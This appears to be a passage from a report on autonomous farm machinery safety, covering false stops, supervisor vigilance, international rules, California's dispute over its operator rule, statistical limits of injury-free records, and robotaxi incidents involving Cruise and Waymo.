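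### False stops and the temptation to lower the sensitivity

A combine that takes ten images a second during a 300-hour season takes 10.8 million images, so even a tiny error rate per image can produce many false stops. In the table, each false detection is assumed to stop the machine and delay work by three minutes.

| False detections | False stops in a season | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|
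| One in 10,000 images | 1,080 | 54 hours |
| One in 100,000 images | 108 | 5.4 hours |
| One in a million images | 11 | About half an hour |

If two people walked in front of the combine during the season, and the detector made one false detection in every 100,000 images, 108 of the 110 stops would be false. The supervisor would learn that wheat or dust causes almost every stop, and might restart the machine after a glance, which could kill someone if a person was still in front of it.

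Lowering the sensitivity is even more tempting because the benefit is immediate. The farmer would notice within a day if a less sensitive setting cut false stops from 108 to 11. If that setting also reduced the share of people detected from 99 to 90 per cent, the combine would miss ten times as many people, but the farmer might not find out for years because people rarely get in the way.

For this reason, a farmer should not be able to change the sensitivity of the safety system freely. A maker could instead offer a slower working speed for when false stops are frequent. At a lower speed, the combine can ignore distant, doubtful objects for longer and still stop in time for a real person. Requiring several detections in a row also helps against brief, random false detections, but not against a clump of weeds that looks like a person in every image.

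If a designer reduces false stops by changing the detection software to ignore flattened wheat, the software may also ignore a person lying on the wheat. Each change of this kind requires new tests with people or dummies, not just a check that the combine stops less often.

### How long a supervisor can pay attention

A person can watch as well, but people are bad at watching for rare events. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and respond to its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

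People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Neither experiment involved a farm. A person walking in a field is easier to spot than a jump on a dial, and a supervisor can stand up and move around. But the volunteers in both experiments knew that targets would appear, while a supervisor might watch a combine for a whole season without anyone walking in front of it. It would be unwise to assume that supervisors do much better than the volunteers over a long harvest day.

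Distance also makes people hard to see. To a supervisor 200 m away, a child whose head and shoulders rise half a metre above the wheat looks about as tall as a mark less than 2 mm high held at arm's length. The combine also blocks the view of anyone directly behind it. A second person on the opposite side of the field would help, but the farm would then need two people to run a machine meant to save labour.

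A remote supervisor sees only what the cameras show. In a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 90-degree view, a person half a metre wide and 50 m away is only about 10 pixels across. A half-second video delay adds another metre of travel at 2 m/s. More seriously, the supervisor and the detection software may depend on the same cameras, so dust on the lens can block the view of both at once, whereas a supervisor at the edge of the field has an independent view.

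Supervisors are therefore better suited to jobs that don't require constant watching, such as checking the field and gates before work starts, responding to alerts, and deciding whether it is safe to restart. The machine should stop before alerting the supervisor, because if it keeps moving while it waits for an answer, someone's safety may depend on how quickly the supervisor responds.

### One supervisor and several machines

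Unmanned machines save more labour if one person can supervise several. If a supervisor watches four machines in turn for ten seconds each, every machine runs unwatched for 30 seconds at a time, during which it can travel 60 m at 2 m/s. The supervisor therefore can't be the main protection for someone who suddenly appears in front of a machine.

Responding to alerts is more manageable. If each machine needs help for six minutes an hour, at unrelated times, two or more machines will need help at once about 5 per cent of the time in a group of four, and about 19 per cent in a group of eight. In practice, alerts will often coincide, since one gust of wind can cover every machine in the field with dust. If the machines have stopped safely, waiting is only an inconvenience, but a queue of stopped machines also puts pressure on the supervisor to restart them quickly.

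The supervisor may also have to manage machines with drivers. In the wheat-harvest example by Felske and colleagues, tractors collect grain and sow the next crop in the same field while the combine works, and the combine's supervisor is responsible for coordinating all of them. This is a reasonable way to avoid confusion over who is in charge, but it takes the supervisor's attention away from the far side of the field when the field is busiest.

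### What the rules require

Rules on supervision vary widely, and most do not specify the supervisor's workload. California's requirement for an operator is unusually strict and has caused a long dispute.

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require autonomous farm machines to work in an enclosed zone, detect people, or both. Detection will be the practical choice for most combines, because even a square four-hectare field has 800 m of edge to enclose, and the combine would soon move on to the next field.

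The regulation also requires a supervisory function, which it defines as remote and "non-permanent" supervision. The supervisor must be able to receive information about the machine's operation and surroundings, including alerts about dangerous situations. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to watch the machine constantly, which is realistic given the experiments on attention. Protection then depends heavily on detection, but the regulation sets no required detection percentage and specifies no test dummy. Makers would normally find such details in a standard, but ISO 18497-2 doesn't include them. The annex to its European edition also refers to the old Machinery Directive, so complying with the standard will not automatically count as complying with the new regulation.

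Australia's 2021 code of practice focuses more on how a farm organises the work. Grain Producers Australia wrote it with two other industry bodies, and makers including John Deere and Kubota contributed. Under the code, makers should assess the risks, explain the remaining ones to buyers and monitor how their machines perform in the field. Farmers should assess each site, control access to the operating zone, train everyone on the farm and record incidents. Staff should know how the system works before they enter the zone.

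Under the code, a supervisor's job is more to manage the work than to keep watch. The section on supervision covers checking that workers are competent, controlling hazards and reporting faults. It sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise or from how far away. The code is not law, but courts can use it as evidence of what a farmer or maker should reasonably have known and done. A farmer can use another method if it is at least as safe.

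It also sets an overall goal that autonomous machines should be at least as safe as conventional ones, even if communications fail. A machine could meet this goal while shifting risk from drivers to bystanders. Taking the driver out of the cab protects the driver from rollovers, so total injuries might fall even if the machine became slightly more dangerous to bystanders, such as walkers on a footpath. A fair comparison should count injuries to drivers and bystanders separately.

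Britain had no clear rules on supervising a harvester when the Regulatory Horizons Council published *Unlocking the Potential of Robotics and Autonomous Systems in Agriculture and Horticulture* (2023). The council, which advises the British government on regulating new technology, reported on workshops with industry and regulators. Machines could work autonomously inside a field but couldn't cross a road. Participants were unsure whether the 2018 edition of ISO 18497 applied to their machines. One said that the industry was happy to supervise harvesting, but that no regulation explained how to do it properly, and that without one they couldn't get insurance.

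That is one participant's account, but it shows why makers may want stricter rules. With a clear requirement, an insurer knows what a careful farmer would have done. The British standards body BSI has since partly filled the gap with BS 8646, a 2023 code of practice for using autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture. Like other British codes of practice, it makes recommendations, which can guide farmers and insurers but don't bind them by themselves.

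Japan's agriculture ministry issued safety guidelines for self-driving farm machines in 2017 and has revised them since. Under the guidelines, makers should assess the risks, build in protective measures and tell users about the remaining risks. Users should keep other people away and watch the unmanned machine from the field or its immediate surroundings, as the Kubota combine's supervisor does from the edge of the field.

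According to Happich and colleagues, the test cases in ISO 18497 drew partly on a test programme for autonomous machines at NARO, a Japanese research institution. Kubota's plan to sell tractors that a farmer can monitor remotely will make such tests more important. A farmer watching on a tablet will usually see only what the cameras show, while a supervisor at the edge of the field can sometimes notice a person the cameras have missed.

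## Safety records and the dispute over California's operator rule

Regulators want to know how many people autonomous farm machines have hurt, but there is little data. In 2025, staff at California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board looked for injury data on autonomous tractors and found hardly any, in California or abroad, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. Most accident reporting systems don't distinguish these tractors from ordinary ones, so if a driverless tractor killed a worker, the official record might not show that it was driverless.

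The lack of data has mattered most in California, which requires farm machines to have an operator at the controls. The board has twice refused makers' requests to change that rule, mainly because it had too little evidence that the machines were safe.

### Who has counted the hours

The largest figure for farms comes from the industry. A representative of the Association of Equipment Manufacturers told the California board that more than 500 autonomous machines had worked more than a million acres in over 40 countries for a total of 350,000 "safe use hours", according to Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA*. That is about 700 hours per machine. He also said that about 50 manufacturers made such equipment and that 31 of the models were driverless, so a driver may have been aboard for some of the hours. It is unclear what made an hour "safe" or whether one with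 a near miss would count.

Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, gave the state more detail. It reported 590 hours of autonomous operation, 40,498 detections of people and no injuries, according to *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022). Berg was a deputy chief at Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, which advises the board and enforces its rules.

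The detections work out at more than one a minute, so the tractor may have counted the same worker many times. The count also leaves out anyone the tractor failed to detect. Most of the hours probably came from the first stage of a trial in which a trained operator sat on the tractor throughout and could have prevented an accident that the software would have caused.

The academic literature had a similar gap. The 2023 review from the University of Illinois found few papers on risk assessment or on how people and farm robots work together. Issa, its corresponding author, thought the safety standards of the time were poorly suited to autonomous machines and expected new ones within a few years. Shutske, Sandner and Jamieson concluded in another 2023 review, *Risk Assessment Methods for Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, that the data needed to estimate the probability of an accident did not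 yet exist.

ISO has since published its revised standard. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Documents, Comment Letters and Emails Shared with Committee Members* (2025) lists two newer papers, one from 2024 on gaps in California's regulation and one from 2025 on risk assessment and data. The staff's search in 2025 found nothing, which suggests that the gap in injury data remained.

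### What an injury-free record proves

A machine that has never hurt anyone may be safe, or it may not have run for long enough. Suppose a type of machine injures people at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of no injuries in N hours is then:

probability of a clean record = e^(−r × N)

If the rate r is 3 ÷ N, the chance of a clean record of that length is about 5 per cent, and at any higher rate it is even lower. Statisticians therefore treat 3 ÷ N as the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

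| Record | Hours without an injury or death | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch's figures | 590 | One in about 200 hours |
| A hypothetical fleet | 100,000 | One in about 33,000 hours |
| The makers' association's claim | 350,000 | One in about 117,000 hours |
| Enough to match the death rate in farm work | 30 million | One in 10 million hours |

The 100,000 injury-free hours in the second row are consistent with a true rate as high as three injuries per 100,000 hours. The true rate could be far lower, but 100,000 hours are too few to show that on their own.

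The last row starts from a death rate of about 20 per 100,000 full-time American farm workers a year. At 2,000 hours each, 100,000 workers put in 200 million hours a year, so the rate is one death per 10 million hours. The fleet of 1,000 combines imagined earlier, each working 300 hours a year, would have to run for a century without a death to reach the target of 30 million hours. A vice president of Sabanto, which makes autonomous tractors, quoted a higher official rate of 26 deaths per 100,000, according to Agri-Pulse. That rate would lower the target only to about 23 million hours.

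The comparison is also rough because the makers count hours of machine work, while the farm rate is per hour of human work and includes deaths from every cause. Monarch told the board that tractors caused about a third of farm deaths. A fair test would compare a driverless tractor with an ordinary tractor doing the same job.

The formula also assumes that the injury rate stays constant. If a maker replaces the detection software after 50,000 hours, the earlier hours may be weak evidence of how safe the new version is. Pooling different makers' machines can also hide one maker's bad design behind another's careful one. If the association's 350,000 hours were split equally among 50 makers, each would have 7,000, enough to rule out only rates above about one injury in 2,300 hours.

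Where the machine ran matters most when interpreting its safety record. A tractor that works for 100,000 hours in empty fields will injure nobody even if its cameras are broken. Its record is good evidence that keeping people out prevents injuries, but it doesn't show that the tractor can detect a person.

### Recording encounters instead of waiting for injuries

Waiting for 30 million hours is impractical, and an unsafe machine could kill several people in that time. In *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, Shutske, an agricultural safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed collecting a different kind of evidence. Shutske and ten colleagues developed the proposal in the 2025 paper on risk assessment and data. They want makers to record what a machine encountered, how its safety functions responded, and the conditions, for successes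 as well as close calls. Makers would then pool these records anonymously by task and sensor type, such as lidar on tractors doing tillage.

A log like this is useful much sooner because machines meet people far more often than they injure them. As the previous section explained, 2,995 encounters without a miss would show with 95 per cent confidence that a system detects at least 99.9 per cent of people in one set of conditions. If a tractor met somebody in its path once every ten hours, a fleet would record that many encounters in about 30,000 hours, a thousandth of the time needed to show that it matches the death rate. Detection rates and death rates measure different things, since a tractor can detect someone and still fail to stop, but the log would record that failure too.

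A machine can't log a person it didn't detect, so makers would need a second record to check against, such as video that someone reviews afterwards, tags worn by workers, or another sensor. Suppose a tractor's camera detects 90 people, its lidar detects 80, and 72 are on both lists. The camera has found 72 of the lidar's 80, or 90 per cent. If the two sensors miss people independently, the camera's 90 detections are about 90 per cent of everyone there, so about 100 people were present and both sensors missed about two of them. The true number missed is higher if tall vines hide the same people from both sensors.

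Pooled data can also be hard for regulators to use. Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards, proxy data in autonomous agriculture* reported that a Cal/OSHA engineer asked at the first meeting of California's advisory committee how a regulator could review a tractor whose cameras and lidar came from different makers. Good records for a sensor on one tractor don't show how it will work with another tractor's software. An official from the state's pesticide department warned that agencies lacked the staff to sift through so much data, which might be obsolete by the time they received it. Regulators could reduce the work by asking for records of every close call but only a sample of the routine encounters.

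### Haul trucks in mines

Driverless haul trucks, which carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines, are the closest comparison with a longer history. A director at the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, arguing for trials on working farms, told the California board that the trucks had logged more than nine million miles, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*. The mileage doesn't show how safe the trucks are without a count of injuries and collisions over the same distance.

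The way mines introduced automation is more informative. Shutske considers mining and construction the nearest equivalents to farming, and points to their slow, controlled trials and highly defined operating spaces. A mining company can control an area more strictly than a farmer who closes a wheat field, by closing off the area where the trucks run, training everyone who enters it and fitting other vehicles with devices that report their positions.

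Closing the area doesn't remove the danger to people who still have to work inside it. *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* (2015), published by Western Australia's mines regulator, describes a 2014 accident at a mine in the state. A driverless truck turned across the path of a water cart with a driver aboard, and the two collided. A fence around the site would not have prevented the collision, because the water cart was allowed to be there. The driver of a tractor collecting grain beside an unmanned combine faces a similar danger.

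The mining evidence therefore supports using autonomous machines in closed zones more than it supports using them among people on foot. A vineyard where pickers walk between the rows is a much harder case, and California's dispute is about workplaces of that kind.

### The operator rule

California has required an operator at the controls of moving tractors since about 1960. The present wording, from 1977, requires somebody to be "stationed at the vehicular controls" while a self-propelled farm machine is in motion. The board reviewed the rule in 1985 and kept it. According to Agri-Pulse, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines, both of which had killed or injured field workers.

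The rule has a narrow exception for machines guided by a furrow. The operator may walk nearby if they can see the path and any workers, stay within 10 feet (3 m) of the controls, and keep the machine to 2 mph (3.2 km/h). Federal safety rules don't require an operator on board. The California Farm Bureau complains that the state's rule covers only farms, while similar machines in California run without riders in parks and along roadsides.

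The Association of Equipment Manufacturers filed the first petition in November 2018, asking for permission to run autonomous equipment without an operator on board as long as the user followed the maker's instructions. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019) denied the petition in May 2019, after Cal/OSHA advised that there was very little data to establish a safety record. The proposed wording was also weak because it would have let each maker decide what counted as safe use.

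### Monarch's trial

Cal/OSHA then spent 19 months negotiating a trial with Monarch. In August 2021 it granted a temporary exemption, which it calls an experimental variance, for three tractors at two vineyards. Berg attached the conditions to his evaluation. They are a detailed example of restricting the surroundings of a machine:

- The tractors could do only certain vineyard jobs, such as mowing and spraying, at up to 3.1 mph (5 km/h).
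- They could not cross public roads or use one vineyard's slopes.
- They could work at night only if lights made the warning signs readable.
- Workers had to wear reflective vests and could not wear headphones, lie down or sleep in the field.
- Someone had to test the detection system every morning.

The trial had three stages. In the first, a trained operator stayed on the tractor for at least 500 hours or a year, whichever took longer. The second allowed another 500 hours with an operator elsewhere on the site, who could watch the video feed and stop the tractor. Monarch could move on only if there had been no injuries, accidents or close calls. The permission defined a close call as a person having to move quickly because the tractor seemed about to touch them. In the third stage, the remote operator would keep monitoring the video, and Monarch would report every six months.

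The tractor had to give a warning when it detected someone 16 to 33 feet away, start braking between 7 and 16 feet, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 m). Those distances leave ample room for a person standing still, because the tractor would travel about 1.9 m before stopping, given the one-second delay and the braking assumed in earlier sections. But if a worker walked towards it at 1.5 m/s from 16 feet (4.9 m) away, the gap would shrink to about half a metre by the time the tractor stopped. The tractor wouldn't hit the worker, but it would break the 7-foot rule unless the warning made the worker stop first.

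In February 2022, Cal/OSHA staff visited a test field and found that the workers had been moved out of it. Berg wrote that this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to see whether the tractor could avoid people. Monarch's chief of staff later told the board that the trial covered spraying and weeding, when no employees would be there anyway. He said that Cal/OSHA had banned workers from coming within 16 feet, according to Agri-Pulse. The conditions Berg attached contain no such ban, although Cal/OSHA may have added one later.

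Both sides were partly right. The rules on vests and sleeping make sense only if Cal/OSHA expected workers in the field, but the permission limited the tractors to jobs that people seldom do alongside a machine. A trial of those jobs could show that the tractors were safe in an empty vineyard, but it was unlikely to produce much evidence about their safety around workers.

### The second refusal

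Monarch had filed its own petition in December 2021, while the trial was still running. It proposed making many of the trial's conditions permanent, including the two 500-hour stages and the 7-foot stopping distance. Even after 1,000 hours without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as one injury in about 330 hours, so those stages could reveal only a very dangerous machine.

Cal/OSHA and the board's own staff disagreed about the petition. Berg, for Cal/OSHA, judged 590 hours too few to show that the tractor was as safe as one with an operator at the controls, and recommended denying the petition. Kernazitskas (2022), in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, wanted the board to set up an advisory committee. He thought the existing rule might leave it unclear whether someone watching a tractor on a laptop was "stationed at the vehicular controls". He added that a new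 rule could treat empty fields differently from fields with workers in them.

The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board sided with Cal/OSHA, finding the rule unambiguous and saying that it was premature to start writing a new one before the trial had finished. Several members also objected that Monarch had not involved farmworker unions or labour groups, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. One member, an Operating Engineers union official, accused Monarch of misleading the board by choosing farms with no labour representation (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022).

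At a later hearing, the board again declined to appoint a committee until it had more data from Monarch. The board was relying on one company's trial at two vineyards to settle a question about every kind of driverless farm machine in the state.

### Empty fields and the advisory committee

Cal/OSHA changed its position in an August 2024 memo, which said that farmers could use driverless machines when no workers were present because an empty field was not a workplace under its jurisdiction. *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* (Hampton, 2025) describes how this helped GUSS, a Californian maker of driverless orchard sprayers. One supervisor in a pickup at the edge of the field monitors up to eight sprayers on a laptop. The sprayers travel at about 2 mph and have lidar and bumpers that shut off the engine on contact. The supervisor wears a vest that makes any sprayer within 30 feet pause.

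The memo relies first on keeping people away, which follows the usual order of risk reduction. But that works only while somebody keeps the field empty. A worker who returned for a forgotten jacket would depend on the lidar and the bumper for protection.

For fields with workers in them, Cal/OSHA's chief, Debra Lee, suggested starting with machines under 500 pounds (227 kg) and 20 horsepower that moved no faster than 2 mph. At those limits, a robot would have about 90 joules of kinetic energy. The Kubota combine with an empty tank has about 120 times as much at 2 m/s. A light robot is much less likely to crush someone, although a blade or a spray nozzle can injure a person whatever the robot weighs. The limits would have excluded Monarch's 40-horsepower tractor, and the board's chair, Joseph Alioto, objected that they would cover very few machines.

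In November 2024, the board ordered its staff to set up the committee it had previously refused. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) lists the committee's goals, which included a plan for collecting data. The 26 members came from manufacturers, farm groups, unions, universities and state agencies. They met three times in 2025. At the last meeting, in Salinas in August, they watched a driverless tractor at work.

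The staff then gave the board four options. The first would allow only light, slow, low-powered machines among workers. The second would require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing, as California does for self-driving cars. Under the third, Cal/OSHA would approve each machine before it went on sale, and makers would have to report accidents and near misses promptly. The fourth was to make no new rule.

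Growers and makers disliked the first three. The winegrape growers' association warned that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA, and an investor said start-ups could run out of money while waiting a year for a permit. Those are reasonable objections to approving each machine, but not to reporting near misses. The state could require the reports without the approvals to get some of the data it has lacked since 2019.

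### What the two sides disagree about

Makers and growers compare driverless tractors with ordinary ones. A Cal/OSHA engineer told the board that tractors had killed 14 people in California from 2017 to 2022, nine of them by crushing. A tractor with nobody aboard can't roll over onto its driver, and a driverless sprayer keeps the driver away from pesticides. Michael Miiller of the winegrape growers' association argued that the rule therefore creates "a needless risk". He also thought putting a person on an autonomous tractor adds a chance of human error.

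This argument is strong for spraying an empty vineyard but weaker for crops such as lettuce and broccoli, where Berg noted that harvest crews walk beside the tractors. Removing the driver there protects one person but may put a dozen others at greater risk.

Farmworkers' representatives focus on the people on foot. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation warned that dust, mud or branches could block or damage the sensors. According to Agri-Pulse, Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation complained that the only evidence of safety came from the industry itself. One board member expected accidents to go unreported and said she would trust the data only if unions were involved. Berg warned that robots could set the pace of work and push people into heat illness or strain, which collision records would not show.

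Some of the opposition is also about jobs. At one hearing, the head of a robotics company complained that a panel on safety had spent much of its time on job losses. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, so neither the makers' clean records nor the unions' warnings should settle the question alone. Not all farmworkers agree with the unions. Hernan Hernandez, a former farmworker who directs the California Farmworker Foundation, said that workers cared about safety but also wanted better-paid work with the new machines. He wanted more farmworkers in the discussions because they know the terrain. A labour coalition quoted in NorthBay biz's *Rise of the machine* complained that wine companies and robot makers had not started talking to vineyard workers.

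Tim Bucher, who runs the tractor-automation company Agtonomy, would avoid the problem by treating the software as the operator. In Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025), he claimed that artificial intelligence was already at least as good as a person at driving and making decisions. He is assuming what the board wants makers to prove. His proposal would also remove the person who is there under the rule to notice when the software is wrong.

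Miiller described the result as an impasse. Unions want data from Californian farms, but the rule prevents growers from collecting it. Data from elsewhere might help, and Sabanto says it repeatedly offered Cal/OSHA its records from four other states. Board staff and labour representatives answered that Midwestern row crops differ too much from Californian farming. That difference matters for injury rates, which depend on how many people are in the field, but a camera's record of detecting people in dust could still be useful in both places.

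The impasse is also less complete than Miiller suggests. A maker can legally fit cameras and detection software to an ordinary tractor, leave the driver in charge, and record whether the software detects each worker and when it would have stopped the tractor. This would supply most of the data Shutske wants, from real crews working in Californian crops, without anyone's safety depending on the software. These tests could show which machines are ready for a supervised trial, though not what happens once the driver is gone.

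### The position at the end of August 2026

The operator rule was still in force on 31 August 2026, when The Mendocino Voice (2026) reviewed the dispute. The board had not given notice of a new rule, and it had not put the subject on any of its agendas that year. The committee had not met for a year. Staff had drafted possible rules but not published them.

Monarch's trial was supposed to supply the evidence, but Cal/OSHA dismissed it in 2024 because no workers had been in the fields. Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025, and its permission was due to run out on 6 August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

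Meanwhile, six driverless robots were working at night in an organic vineyard near Hopland, using ultraviolet lamps to control mildew. Each weighs about 900 pounds, so even these would exceed the weight limit Lee suggested. A person in the field controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner, Angela Godwin, thought the work fitted Cal/OSHA's description of an empty field, but the agency had not confirmed this. It is unclear whether a field counts as empty when the employee supervising the robots is standing in it.

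Godwin's office does not register, inspect or keep a list of such machines. She hears about new ones from growers, public announcements and field days. If one of them injured somebody, the county could not work out how many hours the others had run safely.

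## Public roads and shared workplaces

A combine often has to cross a lane to get from one field to the next. The lane may be only 6 m wide, but the farmer doesn't own it and can't keep other people off it.

### The road between two fields

ISO 18497 does not cover public roads, so it gives makers no guidance on this trip. The last of the five conditions for a working stop is the first to fail here. The machine may not be safe once it has stopped, because a combine that halts on a lane is a barrier 3.64 m wide.

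A supervisor who presses the kill switch on a public road can create a danger. Suppose the combine stops just past a bend, where an approaching driver can see 50 m ahead. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 33 m before braking. Even with hard braking, at 6 m/s², the car will still be doing about 62 km/h when it hits the combine.

The combine could instead wait at the gate until the lane is clear. If it is 6 m long, it has to travel 12 m to get completely across, which takes six seconds at 2 m/s. A car at 80 km/h covers 133 m in that time, so the combine would need a clear view of at least 133 m in both directions, often past a hedge. In the field, it only had to detect an approaching walker 6 m ahead. A breakdown halfway across would still block the lane.

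The simplest solution is for a person to drive the combine across the road. Where it is legal, two people could instead stop traffic for a minute, which would make the crossing a structured environment during that time.

The list of permitted conditions can also go out of date during a longer journey. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* allows driverless heavy trucks to run only on specified routes. But the police can close a route and divert traffic, and the department's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) acknowledges that the diversion may lie outside the truck's operational design domain. If the diversion conflicts with height or weight limits, the maker has to ensure that the truck can park legally while someone checks whether it can get through. A combine diverted towards a low bridge would have the same problem.

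### Rows with pickers in them

A vineyard at harvest is private land, so the farmer can still decide who enters. But the pickers have to be there, so the permitted conditions now include people. The second premise, that the machine is acceptably safe in all permitted conditions, is the first to fail. The machine would have to be safe around someone kneeling behind a crate or stepping backwards out of the vines.

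Stopping whenever a person comes near is not practical either. Monarch's tractor had to stop before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 m). Vineyard rows are often 2 to 3 m wide, so a tractor following that rule could not pass a picker in the same row. Even with a much smaller stopping zone, a machine working among 12 pickers would stop 72 times an hour if each picker entered the zone once every ten minutes. At 20 seconds a stop, it would stand still for 24 minutes an hour.

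Factory robot arms also work beside people, and ISO/TS 15066, a specification for such robots, includes two methods that could carry over to farm machines. One slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it before contact. The other limits the robot's force and pressure so that contact doesn't injure the person. The limits are lower for clamping than for a brief knock because a clamped person can't move away.

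A small fruit cart could probably meet such limits more easily than a tractor. If it weighed 300 kg loaded and moved at 0.5 m/s, it would have about 38 joules of kinetic energy. If it braked automatically at 2 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, it would stop in 16 cm. It could still pin someone's leg against a vine post, and on a slope its weight would keep pressing on the leg after it stopped. A parking brake would then prevent a colleague from pushing the cart away.

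### The minimal risk condition

The first premise fails in a city because a company can list in advance the streets, speed limits and weather that a driverless taxi will meet, but not everything that other people will do. Stopping is also often dangerous, so road engineers require more than an emergency stop.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle reaches it through a "fallback", the response to a system failure or to leaving the operational design domain. A combine's emergency stop ends its movement wherever it is. A car that stopped this way in the fast lane could be hit from behind, so it may be safer for it to keep driving to the roadside. California requires makers to describe how a car with a failing system will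 come to a controlled stop, including, as far as practicable, how it will move a safe distance from the active lanes.

Pulling over is harder than stopping in place because the car has to steer, monitor the road and choose a place to stop after something has already gone wrong. Unlike braking, it doesn't work if the software cannot locate the car.

The term "minimal risk condition" also implies more safety than its definition requires. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be the lowest possible, and that SAE J3016, which defines the term, says safety is outside its scope. He examines a crash in which the car had already stopped, then made the injuries worse by trying to reach a minimal risk condition.

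### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. The robotaxi was empty, and nobody was monitoring it continuously from elsewhere. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the junction against her signal. The times below come from Koopman's reconstruction.

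| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing while the robotaxi is accelerating |
| −4.7 | She has crossed the robotaxi's lane and stops in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), then runs over her |
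| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The Nissan's driver, who fled, hit her first. The robotaxi could have avoided hitting her too if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but its software sent the brake command about half a second later. The software had been tracking her and the Nissan and had predicted paths consistent with a collision between them, but it did not treat that as a danger.

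Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent, an engineering consultancy commissioned by General Motors, found three errors behind the car's second movement. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the wrong location for the car. It classified the crash as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

The car dragged her 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It stopped because a wheel was slipping, not because the software had recognised her. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). One of its cameras had her lower legs in view throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

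Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. No supervisor could have intervened in the twentieth of a second between the car stopping and moving again. On a farm machine, ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to last until a person deliberately resets it. A similar rule for any stop after a collision would have prevented the dragging. Koopman likewise argues that the car should have needed at least an override from the remote staff before it moved. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that Cruise could have kept a safety driver in the car while still developing the technology.

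Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but the system as a whole could not cope with an event that human drivers would have recognised as a collision. The reliability figures used for machine controls count breakdowns, so they would be of little help in understanding this crash.

### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, the opposite behaviour caused trouble in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo, which runs the city's robotaxis, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed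 up and some cars waited in the road.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes during the outage, a figure city officials took from Waymo's data. At 5:46 pm, the mayor texted that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco described three events that directly affected the fire department's response and long waits for emergency dispatchers. Waymo's representative told the regulator that its cars had obstructed responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). These accounts are compatible, because most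 stalled cars will not have been in front of a fire engine. The city admitted that its own records could not give a complete picture.

A system that works on ordinary days can still stall like this. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes two minutes to answer. If each moving car asks for help once every five hours, the fleet makes about 200 requests an hour, which keeps about seven workers busy. During a power cut, each moving car might ask every ten minutes. The 20 workers can answer 600 requests an hour, which is as many as 100 moving cars would make. Once the backlog stabilizes, the other 900 cars are stopped, waiting an average of an hour and a half for an answer.

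Hiring more workers would help, but this fleet would need about 170 to keep five-sixths of its cars moving. The stopped cars can also block one another. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since been giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the backlog, but it also leaves more decisions to the software.

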